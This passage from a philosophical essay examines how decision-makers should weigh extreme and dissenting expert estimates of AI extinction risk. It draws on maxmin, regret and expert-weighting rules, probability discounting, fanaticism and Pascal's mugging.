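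People also have limited weight to give to other people's views. Many groups have been sure that the world was about to end, and nobody can give 10% of their weight to more than ten of them. One participant in a debate about deferring to Yudkowsky said that he gives an arbitrary critic well under 0.1%, because he would otherwise run out quickly. The pessimists have to pass the same tests as any other dissenter to get their 10%, and selection effects make this harder. In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter complained that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk at 1–10% when, by his account, over 80% of specialists at several AI safety groups put it above 10%. Carlsmith doubted that figure and replied that selection effects were strong, and that safety researchers were not in the same position as the scientists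 on the UN's climate panel. His own range, from 0.1% to 40%, still included many of their estimates.

The floor of 9% also depends on averaging probabilities. Averaging log-odds instead, with 10% weight on an estimate of 90% and 90% weight on one of 0.1%, gives 0.25%. But Kokotajlo's argument assumes that only one group is right, and in that case the ordinary average applies.

In the dialogue *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, one participant argues for deferring considerably to sceptical superforecasters because they have a proven skill at turning vague considerations into calibrated probabilities. The other objects that a bet on extinction never pays out, so the best strategy in a prediction market is to answer 0%. The first replies that these forecasters were anonymous and had no money at stake. The second then argues that people who ignore rare disasters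 will look slightly better in every period without one, so good short-range forecasters may systematically underestimate such disasters. The first agrees that this is a reason to defer a little less, but finds it implausible that practice at forecasting makes people worse at long-range questions.

They also disagree about trends. The sceptic cites AI Impacts' collection of about 35 technologies and recalls that only explosive power broke sharply from its trend. Nuclear weapons caused that break, which supports the other participant's point that trends reveal little about the worst cases. The XPT doesn't settle the matter, because neither forecasters with high risk estimates nor those with low ones were clearly more accurate on its shorter-term questions.

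If each side gives the other the same weight, their estimates move by equal amounts. Suppose a worried expert at 20% and a superforecaster at 0.38% each give the other a weight of 30%. The expert falls to 14.1% and the superforecaster rises to 6.3%, a change of 5.9 percentage points for both. The superforecaster's estimate is then 16 times as high as before, while the expert's has fallen by less than a third. Deference can have an equally large effect on estimates near certainty, so it does not only favour pessimists. Someone at 99% who gives a 10% weight to a sceptic at 0.1% falls to 89%, which makes survival 11 times as likely as before. To stay at 99%, they would have to put the chance that the sceptic is right at about 1% or less, even if they were otherwise certain of doom.

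## How worst-case decision rules respond to an extreme estimate

Partial deference still leaves a person with a single number to act on. Maxmin expected utility uses a whole set of priors instead and picks the option whose worst expected result is best. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave it its standard form. If C is the set of priors and u measures how good each outcome is, the value of an option f is

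J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P is the expected value under the probability P.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices fit this formula exactly when they meet five conditions. Three are ordinary requirements, such as ranking options consistently. The fourth is that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a person with no idea whether AI is dangerous might be indifferent between a bet that pays 100 if it is and a bet that pays 100 if it isn't. Half of each bet pays 50 either way, so the mixture removes the uncertainty.

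The theorem doesn't determine which probabilities belong in the set. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2012), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, point out that the set need not match what the decision-maker has heard, since someone who considers every probability possible may still act on only one. The decision-maker must therefore decide separately whether to include a dissenter's estimate, and that decision can matter more than the choice of rule.

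### One precaution and twelve reviewers

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution costs 50 and cuts the risk by a tenth, for example from 20% to 18%. If the risk is p, the expected loss is 1,000p without the precaution and 50 + 900p with it, so the precaution lowers the expected loss only if p is above 50%. Both losses grow with p, so the worst case for each option is at the top of the range, and maxmin favours the precaution only if the top is above 50%.

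The estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers give these results:

| Estimates included | Top of the range | Worst expected loss without the precaution | Worst expected loss with it | Maxmin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 77% | 770 | 743 | Take it |
| One dropped from each end | 65% | 650 | 635 | Take it |
| Two dropped from each end | 30% | 300 | 320 | Decline it |

The recommendation therefore depends on whether one or two reviewers are dropped from each end, and the data gave no reason to prefer either number. However, how many reviewers are dropped only matters if the precaution costs between 30 and 77 units. Below 30, maxmin would favour it even with two reviewers dropped from each end, and above 77, maxmin would reject it even with all twelve included.

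Maxmin doesn't take into account how credible the person with the highest estimate is, or how many others agree. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) illustrates this with ten experts. The range is 0.1 to 0.4 whether nine say 0.4 and one says 0.1, or nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4. Likewise, maxmin leads to the same choice whether Soares alone gives the highest estimate, 77%, or eleven of Carlsmith's reviewers agree with him. Adding a thousand reviewers who all said 1% wouldn't change that choice either.

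Asking more people can change the choice even if the additional people know nothing new. In the earlier example of equally skilled people estimating a true risk of 1%, the highest answer was typically 26% on a panel of 10 and 76% on a panel of 100. A maxmin decision-maker would buy the precaution after consulting the larger panel but not the smaller one.

The lowest estimate makes no difference here, because both options do worse as the risk rises. Thorstad could have said zero or 20% instead of 0.00002%, and the result would be the same. A low estimate matters only if some option does worse as the risk falls. Suppose halting AI development would remove the risk but forfeit benefits worth 400 if AI would have been safe. The expected loss from halting is then 400(1 − p), which is largest at the lowest estimate. Even so, dropping the two lowest reviewers lowers the worst expected loss for halting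 only from 400 to 398, while dropping the two highest lowers the worst expected loss for carrying on from 770 to 300. The low end matters little because maxmin uses ordinary probabilities, and 0.00002% and 0.4% differ by only about 0.4 percentage points.

### Regret and mixed rules

Other rules give the low estimates more influence. Minimax regret compares each option with the best option at the same probability, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. At a risk of 77%, going without the precaution leaves you 27 units worse off than buying it. At 0.00002%, buying it wastes almost all of the 50 units spent. Buying has the larger maximum regret, so the rule leads to going without the precaution, even when all twelve reviewers' estimates are included.

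In a two-way choice like this one, minimax regret amounts to acting on the midpoint of the range, so with a low estimate near zero it favours the precaution only if the high estimate is near certainty. Adding Yampolskiy to the panel at 99% would not be enough, but adding him at his published 99.999999% would favour the precaution by about 0.00002 units, because Thorstad's estimate is slightly further from zero than Yampolskiy's is from 100%. It is hard to defend a choice that depends on the difference between 99% and 99.999999%.

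Another well-known oddity of minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse its ranking of the first two. Suppose a stronger precaution becomes available that costs 100 and halves the risk. At 77%, the largest regret is now 285 for doing nothing and 258 for the weaker precaution, so the weaker precaution ranks above doing nothing, although nobody has learned anything about either. The stronger precaution has the lowest maximum regret, 100, so the rule selects it.

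A mixed rule, which goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, gives an option's worst case a weight α and its best case the remaining 1 − α. A cautious decision-maker chooses a high α. With all twelve reviewers' estimates included, this rule favours the precaution only if α is above about 65%. If the highest and lowest estimates are dropped, α has to be above 77%. If the two highest and two lowest are dropped, the rule doesn't favour the precaution at any α.

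The next table shows the highest price at which each rule still favours the precaution. The last two rows use a single pooled probability instead of a range.

| Rule | All twelve | One dropped from each end | Two dropped from each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 77 | 65 | 30 |
| Mixed, with 80% weight on the worst case | 62 | 52 | 24 |
| Minimax regret | 38.5 | 32.5 | 15 |
| Expected loss at the mean estimate | 17 | 12 | 7 |
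| Expected loss at the median estimate | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Switching from maxmin to a milder rule lowers the price, but only the median removes the sensitivity to trimming. Dropping two reviewers from each end divides the price by about 2.6 under maxmin and by about 2.3 under the plain mean, but doesn't change it under the median.

A unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if the first is better under every probability in the set, so it doesn't single out the worst case. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses this rule as the standard for an "objectively rational" choice, and maxmin over the same set for a "subjectively rational" one. At a price of 50, Soares and Kokotajlo would buy the precaution and the other ten reviewers would not, so unanimity ranks neither option above the other, and the decision-maker still has to choose.

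### Weights instead of cut-offs

Trimming either keeps an estimate in full or discards it. Crès and colleagues propose a middle course for a decision-maker who isn't sure which expert to trust. The decision-maker chooses a set of acceptable ways to weight the experts, calculates the weighted average of the experts' own valuations under each weighting, and uses the worst result. This rule is an ordinary weighted average when the set contains only one weighting, and becomes full maxmin when every weighting is acceptable, including those that put all the weight on one expert.

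This rule follows from one main condition, which extends aversion to uncertainty from the state of the world to the choice of expert. The condition is that if every expert values an option at least as highly as some weighted average of other options, the decision-maker should too. It doesn't determine which weightings of the experts to accept, so a lone extreme expert can have a small effect on the decision or determine it entirely.

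Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, supply a specific set. They start from equal weights and allow any weighting within a fixed distance b of them. With N experts, this limits the weight on any one person to

1/N + b√((N − 1)/N),

up to a maximum of 1. They present the limit partly as a guard against outliers. If eleven reviewers said 1% and one said 77%, a limit of 25% on any one person would give a worst-case probability of 20%, compared with 77% under full maxmin. The dissenter would count for three times an equal share but could no longer decide the matter alone.

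Carlsmith's actual panel has two very high estimates, so the same limit gives a worst-case probability of about 32%, which is still too low to justify a precaution costing 50. Maxmin would favour the precaution only if the limit rose to about 44%, where the least favourable weighting gives Soares and Kokotajlo 62% of the weight between them. The decision still depends on what limit someone chooses, but the worst-case probability changes gradually with the limit instead of jumping when one person is dropped.

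Athanassoglou and Bosetti tried the method on 14 European experts' forecasts of the cost of solar power. With equal weights, keeping the European Union's research budget at its current level had an expected payoff of about $1.4 billion. Across all possible weightings, the expected payoff ranged from a loss of $3.7 billion to a gain of $22.7 billion. Most of the fall in the worst case had already occurred when the most weight any one expert could receive was 31%. This suggests that several experts shared the pessimistic view, because a limit on individual weights reduces a lone outlier's influence much more than a group's.

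They also describe a case in which the method fails. One expert says the water in a container is freezing, another says it is boiling, and one of them must be right. A set that stays close to equal weights contains only compromises and leaves out both views that could be true. In such a case they recommend a distance large enough to allow giving either expert all the weight, or a different method. Anyone who thinks that either Thorstad or Soares must be right about AI faces the same difficulty.

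Gajdos and Vergnaud focus more on the information lost when a decision-maker combines experts' opinions before choosing. In their example, two experts might both say 50%, one might say 25% and the other 75%, or both might say "between 25% and 75%". Averaging gives 50% in both of the first two cases, and taking the full range gives 25% to 75% in both of the last two. Their rule instead evaluates each option separately under each expert's opinion, then combines the results using whichever weighting in a given set is worst for that option. This lets a decision-maker dislike disagreement and vagueness to different degrees. Someone who takes the midpoint of a vague range but gives the gloomier expert up to 60% of the weight would use 50% in the first and third cases and 55% in the second.

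People seem to treat disagreement among experts differently from vagueness, but they don't agree on which is worse. Gajdos and Vergnaud cite experiments in which insurance professionals charged higher premiums when experts disagreed than when experts were vague. Engineering students in Paris found vague experts more alarming.

Under this rule, an expert loses no weight for giving an extreme estimate. Gajdos and Vergnaud assume that the decision-maker has already selected and vetted the experts, and learns nothing about their reliability from their estimates. That assumption is sensible for a standing committee, but it rules out the usual reason for trimming, which is that an estimate of 99.999999% is itself a sign of error.

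Another family of rules gives a lone dissenter even more influence. Hill (2025), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, contrasts ordinary averaging with a rule under which the decision-maker considers every probability but penalises each one according to its distance from the nearest expert's estimate. Soares's 77% is itself an expert's estimate, so it carries no penalty, however far it is from everyone else's. Somewhat higher figures carry a small penalty, in case all the experts are slightly wrong. Hill instead proposes seeking a consensus through compromise, with each person's expertise allowed to vary by question. A computer scientist's view could then count for more on how fast AI will improve than on whether governments could contain it.

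### Reliability thresholds and rising stakes

A decision-maker can also exclude an estimate because it is poorly supported, whether or not it is extreme. In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) score each probability by the reliability of the evidence behind it. The decision-maker keeps the probabilities whose scores reach a chosen threshold and considers the worst case among them. With a threshold of 0.5, Soares's 77% would set the top of the range if it scored 0.6 and have no influence if it scored 0.4. Credibility therefore matters under this rule, but a small difference in score around the threshold can determine whether an estimate has no influence or sets the worst case.

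In *Confidence and decision* (2013), Brian Hill lets the threshold depend on the stakes. In his example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 seems representative, and the governor approves the factory. The next proposal for the same land is a field of genetically modified maize. The chance that its pollen reaches the ordinary crop is the same, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger, and the governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate.

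Maxmin with a fixed set of probabilities can't explain this, because multiplying all the gains and losses by a thousand never changes which option it selects. Hill gives the example of an urn of a million balls, of which at least 990,000 are certainly blue. The governor's advisers, who haven't counted, estimate that at most ten are red. The smaller bet pays $10,000 for a blue ball and loses $1 million for a red one. If the governor trusts the advisers, the bet's worst expected value is a gain of $9,989.90. The larger bet is the same with every sum multiplied by a thousand. If the governor relies only on what is certain, the chance of a red ball could be as high as 1%, and the larger bet's worst expected value is a loss of $100,000. Accepting the smaller bet and refusing the larger one seems reasonable, but under maxmin it requires two different sets of probabilities.

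Hill therefore replaces the single set with a series of sets, each inside the next. Larger sets support vaguer conclusions, but the decision-maker has more confidence in them. A cautiousness coefficient assigns larger sets to decisions with higher stakes. The decision-maker then applies maxmin, or another rule, to the assigned set.

Climate scientists already report something similar. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) uses the example of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The UN's climate panel gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and a very likely upper limit of 5°C. A minor decision might use the best estimate, while a plan for sea walls might use the upper limit.

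Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, also compares the sets to circles within a scientific community. The leading scientists are at the centre, followed by all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally every member. Agreement among the leading scientists is enough for a minor decision, but a very important decision requires agreement across the whole community. Hill also answers the objection that beliefs shouldn't change with the size of a bet. He says that the beliefs stay the same and the stakes determine which of them are firm enough to use. He shows, too, that someone who follows the approach can't be drawn into a series of bets that is certain to lose money overall.

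The three ranges from Carlsmith's reviewers can serve as an example, with 0.4% to 30% as the smallest set and the full range as the largest. If the loss were 1 unit and the precaution cost 0.05, a decision-maker who used the smallest set for such low stakes would decline the precaution. At the original stakes of 1,000 and 50, the same person might use the largest set and buy it. Soares's estimate would determine that decision but would not affect the smaller one.

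This approach improves ordinary policy decisions but helps little with extinction. Because the stakes are so high, a cautious decision-maker will usually end up with the largest set, and applying maxmin to it brings back the problem of the lone extreme estimate. The approach does make people rank opinions by how well supported they are. If Soares's argument deserved more confidence than most of the moderate estimates, his 77% would belong in an inner set, whereas trimming would have removed it first.

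A failed prediction is a further reason to drop a prior. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, notes that if some of the admitted probabilities made an observed event very unlikely, this may be a reason to disregard them. Survival for a century would eliminate the estimates of near-certain catastrophe, but most of the others would remain.

### Must a cautious decision-maker include every expert?

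The precautionary principle is, roughly, that governments should guard against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no version of it can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He later defended it as a rule about what to believe. Part of that rule is his "ecumenical principle", under which policymakers should consider the views of all the experts, including those who are neither prominent nor influential. Policymakers must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some believe, and must not believe what none of them believes.

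Peterson opposes averaging expert estimates because it makes the evidence look more precise than it is. This is a fair complaint about averaging 0.01% and 99%, which gives about 50%, a figure neither expert accepts. But his own rule lets a policymaker side with the famous experts and ignore the rest, which the ecumenical principle was meant to prevent. The rule also ignores how strongly each expert holds their view.

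Keeping the experts' probabilities as a set solves both problems. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue that a group's opinion need not be a single probability even if each member's is. They show that a set can meet several reasonable requirements at once, which no standard way of averaging can do. If one expert says 0.01% and another says 99%, the set shows how much they disagree.

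But describing a disagreement fairly is different from acting on it. Including every view in the set treats all the experts equally. If a policymaker then applies maxmin to that set, the most alarming expert's view alone determines the decision, while applying unanimity gives every expert a veto. A policymaker can accept the ecumenical principle, read each dissenter's arguments and publish the whole range, and still give the dissenters limited weight in the decision.

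Including everyone's estimate doesn't even guarantee caution. Suppose a thirteenth reviewer thinks the precaution would raise the risk from 80% to 90%, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless rival. The worst expected loss is now 800 without the precaution and 950 with it, so maxmin rejects it. Adding one reviewer has reversed the choice, and adding another with a different theory could reverse it again.

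The verdict of a worst-case rule therefore depends heavily on who counts as an expert. Adding an expert can widen the range of estimates but never narrow it. If everyone who answered the 2023 survey of AI researchers counts, the top of the range is at least 70%, and maxmin would favour the precaution at a price of 50. A panel restricted to people who have studied AI risk closely would keep Soares and Yampolskiy but lose many sceptical engineers. A panel of superforecasters would be chosen for accuracy on questions unlike this one.

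Choosing the members after seeing their estimates amounts to trimming. It would be fairer to set criteria in advance, such as published work on the question or a record of relevant forecasts, and keep everyone who meets them. The cut-off would still be somewhat arbitrary, because no amount of expertise or evidence is obviously enough. People who narrowly miss it may also have a small chance of being right about an enormous loss, so excluding them raises the problem of fanaticism.

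## Whether ignoring a dissenter amounts to ignoring a small probability

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that any chance of a good or bad outcome, however small, outweighs a sure thing if the outcome is large enough. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it for gains. For any finite gain and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite gain such that having that probability of the larger gain, and otherwise nothing, is better than having the smaller gain for certain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, adds the version for losses, which is the relevant one for extinction. For any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite loss such that accepting the smaller loss for certain is better than running that risk of the larger one. Philosophers use the word as a technical term, and some accept the view.

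Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value is a fanatic in this sense. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) describes a donor choosing between a charity that will certainly save a thousand lives and research with a one in a billion billion chance of creating a billion billion billion happy lives. The research has the higher expected value, at a billion lives, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

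### Where the small number comes in

A dissenter who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 95% is asking others to act on a large probability, but a listener may have only a small credence, or degree of belief, that the dissenter is right. If that credence is 1% and the listener otherwise expects no risk, the listener's estimate of the risk is 1% of 95%, or 0.95%. The table repeats this calculation for other credences, using a world population of 8.2 billion.

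| Credence that the dissenter is right | Risk added, in percentage points | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 390 million |
| 1% | 0.95 | 78 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 780,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000095 | 7,800 |

At a credence of 1%, a listener who already puts the risk at 5% for other reasons should add slightly less, 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.95.

People can care about the first two rows without being fanatics. Homeowners insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any one year. The last row is more awkward, because expected value implies that a listener who is 99.9999% sure the dissenter is wrong should still take the warning as seriously as a certain disaster that kills 7,800 people. Counting future generations makes the figure far larger.

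People are bad at telling small probabilities apart. Wilkinson cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He uses these results to argue that we shouldn't trust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. The results also suggest that someone who dismisses a dissenter as "almost certainly wrong" may be treating 1% as zero.

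### Ignoring outcomes and ignoring people

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). One of his main cases is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, but the player has a three in four chance of winning $4 or less. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in such situations will very probably end up poor and "on death's door" for no good reason.

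Trimming discards people's highest and lowest estimates, much as some decision rules ignore small probabilities. It most closely resembles the version that Barrett describes as tail discounting, which sets aside a gamble's best and worst outcomes up to a fixed probability and evaluates what remains. In both cases, whatever lies in the tail has no influence, however much is at stake.

The probabilities involved are very different, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that people may disregard anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. If each of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers had an equal chance of being right, dropping the highest estimate would mean ignoring a probability of 8.3%, more than 800 times Buffon's limit. Even an analyst who gave Soares only a 1% chance of being right would be ignoring a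 probability 100 times that limit, so Buffon's rule would not justify dropping his estimate.

The two practices also ignore different things. A discounter ignores improbable outcomes, and extinction is not one of them if the other experts put it at 5%. In Barrett's example, a tail discounter gives no weight to a one in a billion billion chance of a wonderful future. In a variation, that future already has a 1% chance whatever the donor does, so it is no longer in the discounted tail and the tiny addition counts in full. By the same reasoning, a tail discounter with a threshold of 1% who hears 5% from most experts should also count the 0.9 percentage points that come from the dissenter.

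Barrett prefers to discount tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. That would remove the dissenter's influence only if nobody else believes in the danger the precaution guards against. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* comes closer to defending trimming, because it distinguishes low objective chances, such as the odds in a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. Someone can refuse to round down the lottery odds and still round down their credence in a theory they find incredible. Dropping a dissenter means rounding down a low credence, though trimmers seldom state what that credence is.

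### Whether the objections to discounting apply to trimming

The usual objection to ignoring small probabilities is that any threshold is arbitrary. Buffon chose his threshold because a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within a day, which mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,000. But the fact that people ignore a risk doesn't show that they should. The philosopher Nicholas Smith replies to the objection that nobody can demand infinite precision, so every decision has some tolerance, which may differ from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require it.

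The complaint applies at least as strongly to trimming. If all estimates get equal weight, dropping the top one ignores a tenth of the probability on a panel of ten and a thousandth on a panel of a thousand. Smith's defence doesn't help much here, because taking a tenth into account doesn't require infinite precision.

Another objection is that the result of discounting depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each outcome is so unlikely that a simple discounter would ignore them all. Cibinel, in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), argues that discounters need a procedure for distinguishing harmless cases like this from troublesome ones, and that any such procedure either brings back fanatical verdicts or makes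 their preferences cyclic.

Trimming always keeps the middle of the panel, so it can't ignore everybody, and Pruss's example doesn't count against it. But it is very sensitive to how many people share a dissenting view. Suppose one member of a panel of 50 says 95%. Dropping one estimate from each end removes it. If that member then persuades nine colleagues, the same cut leaves nine estimates of 95%, and the view goes from having no influence to setting the top of the range. Yet the colleagues may have added no evidence, in which case the credence that the view is right should hardly change.

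A discounter who judged each dissenter separately would make the opposite mistake. Suppose ten dissenters have ten unrelated reasons for alarm, and the discounter gives each a 0.5% chance of being the one who is right. A discounter who ignores probabilities below 1% will ignore all ten, even though there is a 5% chance that one of them is right.

Judging views instead of people does not solve this problem, because views can be split too. Suppose one member of a panel of ten puts the risk from AI-designed diseases at 60%, and another puts the risk from an AI takeover at 60%. If the organisers ask about each danger separately and drop the highest and lowest answers to each question, they remove both estimates. If they ask about AI as a whole, the same rule removes only one of the two high answers.

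Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude a possibility become insensitive to how likely it is and how bad it would be. Trimming an expert's estimate has the same effect, since the estimate could rise from 77% to 99% without changing the result. *Against the de minimis principle* objects that thresholds can lead people to ignore even a certain death. For instance, if exactly one of a million people will die, each of them may disregard a one-in-a-million risk. The risk of ignoring dissenters adds up in a similar way. A government that dismisses lone warnings about 100 different technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of being right, has a 63% chance of having dismissed at least one that was right.

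Discounting can also expose people to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Trimming combined with maxmin has the same weakness. Suppose eight members of a panel of ten put a risk at 1%. The ninth puts it at 95% if a coming test of an AI system is positive and 1% if it is negative, and the tenth holds the reverse. Everyone thinks the two results are equally likely, so before the test both dissenters put the risk at 48%. Dropping one estimate from each end leaves a top estimate of 48%, so the committee values a precaution at 48 units and buys it for 20. After the test, one dissenter moves to 95% and the other to 1%. Trimming removes the 95%, so the committee now values the precaution at only 1 unit and sells it for 5. It loses 15 units whatever the test shows, and no longer has the precaution.

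A committee could avoid the trap by looking ahead or by using the plain average of all ten estimates, which is 10.4% before the test and after either result.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

If discounting has so many problems, perhaps we should accept fanaticism. Wilkinson argues that we should, because every way of denying it has worse implications. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a survey by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, sets out the main arguments.

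One argument for fanaticism starts with a person who has a year to live. The devil offers ten years of happy life with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise immediate death. The person accepts. The devil then keeps offering new trades, each with ten times as many years and a probability of success 0.1% lower, in relative terms, than the last. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra years is less than one in 10²¹. To avoid fanaticism, the person must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would accept 9,205 trades and refuse the next, although it offers ten times as many years for almost the same risk. Wilkinson considers such sensitivity to small differences in probability absurd.

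Another argument concerns whether events on a distant planet should affect what we do here. Suppose a safe option creates one happy life, and a risky one has a 40% chance of creating four. The planet's population is also uncertain, and nothing we do can affect it.

| Probability | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
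| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both totals are always at least one, but the risky total has an 80% chance of reaching two, against 60% for the safe one, and is also more likely to reach three and four. Under a principle called stochastic dominance, the risky total is therefore better. If the planet is irrelevant to our choice, the risky option must also be better by itself. If the planet's population could be anything from zero to a million, instead of zero to three, the same argument applies to a one-in-a-million chance of about a million lives.

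Russell doesn't find this persuasive, because the principle that distant events are irrelevant fails in general. Suppose a St. Petersburg game pays in happy lives, and a slightly worse version always pays one life fewer. Two copies of the better game, one here and one on the planet, should then be better than two copies of the worse one. But the coin flips can be linked so that both pairs always pay the same total number of lives. The two better games pay the same prize, and a bonus coin decides which of the worse games pays one life while the other pays twice that prize minus one. The better pair would then be better than a pair with exactly the same results, which is impossible.

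A defender of fanaticism can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is enough for the planet argument. Russell accepts that the restricted version still supports fanaticism, but the restriction makes the principle look less obvious. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

A third argument, Wilkinson's "Indology Objection", concerns what people would do if they learned more. Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance prefers the risky option while the planet's population is unknown, but would switch to the safe option on learning the population, whatever it was. It seems irrational to make a choice that one would reverse whatever one learned. Russell replies that the general rule against such choices is inconsistent with fanaticism, though again a restricted version of the rule supports fanaticism.

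The St. Petersburg game is worth more to a fanatic than any prize it can pay, because every prize is finite. So a fanatic would give up whatever prize they won for a new game. Barrett uses this to defend moderation, his name for rejecting fanaticism. He argues that some objections to moderation affect only certain kinds of it, and that fanatics face nearly identical versions of the others. He also finds fanaticism's practical consequences absurd, since it implies that if infinite value is possible at all, any chance of it beats any finite good, and people should spend their lives chasing tiny differences in that chance. Wilkinson would reply that our intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, but Barrett says that his own objections get stronger the more he reflects on them.

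Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, defends a position between the two. He shows that, under some very modest assumptions, anyone who rejects fanaticism in every form must have circular preferences. For example, suppose someone always prefers saving one more life for certain to a one-in-a-million shift in the chance of any outcome, and is offered a series of changes to a lottery with a million equally likely tickets. At each step, every ticket's prize rises by one life, and then a ticket not yet chosen loses a million. The person approves of every step, but after a million steps each ticket has gained and lost a million lives, so the lottery is the same as at the start. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should favour a view that lets them leave some of these options unranked.

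That seems the most reasonable response to arguments that lead both sides to strange results. It gives no reason to ignore a dissenter who has a 1% chance of being right, since the dispute is about far smaller probabilities.

### Pascal's mugging

The practical worry about listening to every dissenter is that anyone could then steer policy by naming a large enough danger. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky devised in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. In Hiller and Hasan's retelling, *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the next day. Pascal declines, and later says that the chance of the mugger keeping such a promise is one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's value. When Pascal still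 doubts him, he claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. Whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh it, which is why Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, says that swindling a fanatic only requires making the lie "big enough".

A dissenter can do little to sway an expected-value calculation by making their p(doom) more extreme, because it can't exceed 100%. If we give the dissenter 1% credence, a move from 95% to 99.999999% adds only 0.05 percentage points to our overall estimate. The stakes have no such limit. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could support at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Even a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of losing that future would count as an expected loss of a trillion lives. Anyone who claims that slowing AI down would forfeit such a future can use the same arithmetic.

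One reply is to limit the stakes. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, even a precaution that would completely remove the danger outweighs a policy certain to save 1,000 lives only if we give the warning of a 95% risk a credence above about one in 7.8 million. This stops the most outlandish muggers but leaves out everyone who might live later. Limiting how much value can count in a decision also has other problems. Barrett describes a world that almost certainly contains ten billion people but has a one in a billion billion chance of containing only one. If ten billion lives is close enough to the limit, adding one life if the world is nearly empty is better than adding 10⁶⁰ lives if it is full, a result he calls worse than fanatical.

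Hiller and Hasan themselves reply that opposite possibilities cancel out. For all Pascal knows, a second stranger is just as likely to reward him equally for keeping his wallet, and the mugger has only drawn his attention to one of these possibilities. A politician could likewise answer a warning that AI will kill everyone by imagining a disaster that only AI could prevent. But possibilities cancel only if they are equally likely and equally important. Hiller and Hasan think the possible effects of driving a car don't cancel, because emissions are more likely to make the world worse than better. If an official gives 1% credence to the warning about AI and 0.4% to an equally severe warning about stopping it, 0.6 percentage points remain after the two are offset.

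Pascal can also lower his credence as the promises grow. In the dialogue he puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

The expected reward is then less than a millionth of a day, however many days the mugger promises. The mugger brings in a boss, who says that 2ˣ other people are silently making the same promise. The expected reward grows without limit again, and Pascal has to choose a steeper formula. The mugger objects that Pascal is choosing his beliefs so that he can keep his wallet.

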